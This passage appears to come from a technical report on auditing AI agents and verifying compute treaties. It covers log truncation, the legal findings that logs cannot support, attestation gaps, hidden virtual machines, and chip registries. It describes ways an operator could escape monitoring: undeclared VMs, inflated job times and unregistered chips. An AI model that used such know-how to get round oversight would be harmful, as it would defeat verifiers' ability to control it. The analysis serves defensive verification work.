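An accurate record can also cover less than its reader assumes. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe measurements by Certisyn, a company that records the state of public web pages. Its register held 4,734 observations of 3,413 addresses. Its software stopped reading any page after 8,388,608 bytes, so the company had to exclude 82 addresses where the software might have read only part of the page. For 74 of these, the reading was exactly that length, and the other eight were compressed files cut off at the limit.

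The software would have calculated a correct hash for each of these readings. The company could have produced the hash inside a TEE, signed it, and had outsiders witness it, but the hash would still have covered only the beginning of a page. Stronger protection against tampering would not have helped, because nobody tampered with anything.

The same thing could easily happen in an audit. Suppose an auditor's software has this limit and each entry in an agent's log takes up 200 bytes. The software will read about 42,000 entries. If the log for March has 60,000, it will miss the last 30%, and the auditor may report in good faith that the log contains no violations.

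Certisyn's figures also show how a simple check can mislead. Of 298 pages whose hash had changed between observations, 294 were still the same length. A monitor that compared only lengths would have correctly reported no change in length for almost 99% of the changed pages.

Ghanem and Al-Bander ask for a separate statement of coverage to address this. Certisyn proposed it as a declaration of scope, which states whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what it excluded and why. Without this declaration, a record can support conclusions only about what the software observed.

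In one reported case, a guardrail package silently failed to load most of its rules. Attesting the package would not have revealed this, since the package was genuine. The record has to list the rules that were in force while the system ran.

A declaration of scope is itself a record, and a dishonest operator can declare that a partial log is complete. Zhao's corollary on completeness rules out fixing this with more of the operator's own records. The declaration is more useful if measured software writes it automatically, for example by marking a reading as incomplete whenever the reading reaches the limit. An auditor can then read the code to check that it does so. The software still can't record anything about events that never reach it.

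### Intact logs and legal questions

Even a complete and unaltered log may not contain a fact needed to apply a law. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) considers yes-or-no questions about particular events. Answering one requires a record of the events that also classifies them in the law's terms, for instance by marking a file as protected data, and includes the relationship between them that the question is about.

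| Question | What an ordinary log shows | What the record also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the firm? | An agent sent a file | The kind of data in the file and whether the recipient was outside the firm |
| Could a person have intervened? | The action took place | Who had the authority to stop it and how long they had |
| Did information cross an internal barrier? | One agent read a file and another sent a message | Whether the message drew on the file |
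| Was the agent's permission valid? | The agent used the permission | When somebody granted or withdrew it and what it covered |

The third question could arise in a bank that permits one agent to read confidential papers about a planned takeover and another to send messages to the trading desk. The bank has still broken the law if information from the papers reached the traders. The log would be the same whether or not the second agent's message drew on the papers, so by the reasoning of Zhao's lemma, it can't show whether that happened.

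Janssen applies this to the EU's AI Act. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events, and Article 14 requires that people can oversee them and intervene. A log can satisfy Article 12 without providing evidence of the oversight Article 14 requires. In Zhao's example, a server logged a person's approval three seconds before the agent sent an email. A quote could prove which software recorded the approval, and the timestamp could be exact, but neither would show that the person had enough time to read the attachment.

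The repair is to label data when it enters the system and keep the label attached through every step that uses the data. In the bank, the takeover papers would have a label, and the second agent's message would inherit it. This fails if the software drops the label when a model summarises the papers, or if an employee copies something from one screen to another. The labels can also be false. Janssen claims only that such a record is necessary, not that it is enough.

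The claim is plausible but untested. Janssen has planned an experiment in which three panels of experts answer the same questions, one using bare logs, one using logs that show where information came from, and one using fully labelled records. If the panel with bare logs answers questions about relationships just as well as the panel with fully labelled records does, the criterion is wrong or too trivial to matter.

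### A second virtual machine

The discussion so far has assumed that the verifier has a quote to examine, but most customers of AI services don't have one. In his survey of ways to govern AI models in use, Ansari found that none of four providers (Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI) let customers request attested inference through their ordinary APIs. The hardware is ready, and he thinks providers could comply within two or three years if a regulator required it.

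Quotes from every known service would still not cover whatever else the operator runs. A quote describes one virtual machine, and the hypervisor can start another on the same server. Gloria Z calls this "the gaping hole" in the plan to build treaty verification on private AI services. The second machine could run a different model with no monitoring. The first can't detect it, because TEEs isolate virtual machines from one another, which keeps users' messages private but also hides undeclared work.

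One fix is to measure the hypervisor too. The server's TPM could record which hypervisor started, and the verifier could accept only one whose code blocks unapproved virtual machines. The verifier would then have to trust the hypervisor, which TEE customers normally don't have to do, and would need to examine a large and complicated program.

### How much the operator could hide

This accounting has to be strict enough to detect the use of 1% of the 10,000 chips' capacity. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, that 1% would reach the draft treaty's threshold of 10²⁴ operations in about 116 days. The operator could get it by using 100 chips all day, or every chip for about 14 minutes a day. A verifier who confirmed that all 10,000 chips were running approved software at noon would learn nothing about those 14 minutes.

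| Hidden share | Days to 10²⁴ operations at full speed | Days at a third of full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (10 chips) | 1,157 | 3,472 |
| 0.32% (32 chips) | 362 | 1,085 |
| 1% (100 chips) | 116 | 347 |
| 5% (500 chips) | 23 | 69 |

To be sure the operator can't reach the threshold within a year, the verifier has to account for 99.7% of the computing, which is all but about 32 chips. If the chips run at only a third of their full speed, the verifier can leave about 95 unaccounted for. This allowance doesn't grow with the total number of chips, because the threshold is a fixed amount of computing. In a country with a million such chips, 32 chips are 0.0032% of the total.

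A verifier can use resource accounting to look for the missing share by comparing declared work with the chips' capacity. Comparing operations is difficult because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If the declared jobs use 40% of the theoretical capacity, the other 60% could be ordinary waiting or include hidden work. Comparing time is easier, because the 10,000 chips provide 240,000 chip-hours a day and the verifier can ask which job occupied each one.

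The operator can then cheat by exaggerating how long its jobs take. Adding 1% to every job would free about 2,400 chip-hours a day, the same as 100 chips working all day. Gloria Z suggests rerunning randomly chosen jobs to catch this, but the verifier would have to time them to well within 1%. The chip's own performance counters would measure this more directly, but NVIDIA switches them off in full confidential mode. Taps and sensors outside the chip don't depend on the operator's declarations, but amounts this small are hard to detect with them.

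### Chips that nobody declared

The hidden chips may also be in another building, where no quote or meter at the declared data centre will detect them. A chip registry addresses this by recording each chip's serial number at the factory, then its owner and location. Few companies make these chips, so the recording has to start in only a few places. Inspectors can visit a site to check that the registered chips are there. The verifier can also match the registry against quotes and request a visit when a chip stops sending them.

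If inspectors can't check every chip, they have to sample. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 100 missing chips, they need to check about 300 chips if the registry lists 10,000, but about 30,000 if it lists a million. Requiring every registered chip to send regular quotes would take less work, if inspectors had already tied each key to its chip.

The registry is weakest for chips sold before it began. Suppose old sales records account for 99% of a million chips. The missing 10,000 would be enough for a second data centre as large as the declared one, and at full speed that data centre would reach the threshold in about 28 hours. New chips can also be missing from the registry if a factory doesn't report them. Inspectors could compare the factory's reported output with its purchases of parts that every chip needs, such as memory, since the suppliers keep their own records.

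The verifier has to rely on intelligence to find chips outside the registry. Satellites and electricity records may reveal a large site, but a hundred chips are much harder to find because they fit in 13 servers. Each server draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so together they need about 130 kilowatts, which an ordinary commercial building can supply. An informant or an intercepted message is more likely than a photograph to reveal them.

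Inspectors can use such evidence to decide where to look, even if other countries don't believe it. If the agreement lets them enter the building and they find an unregistered chip with a training job on it, that would show that the operator's declaration was false. Finding the building empty would show only that the informant was wrong about that address or that the operator had moved the servers before they arrived.
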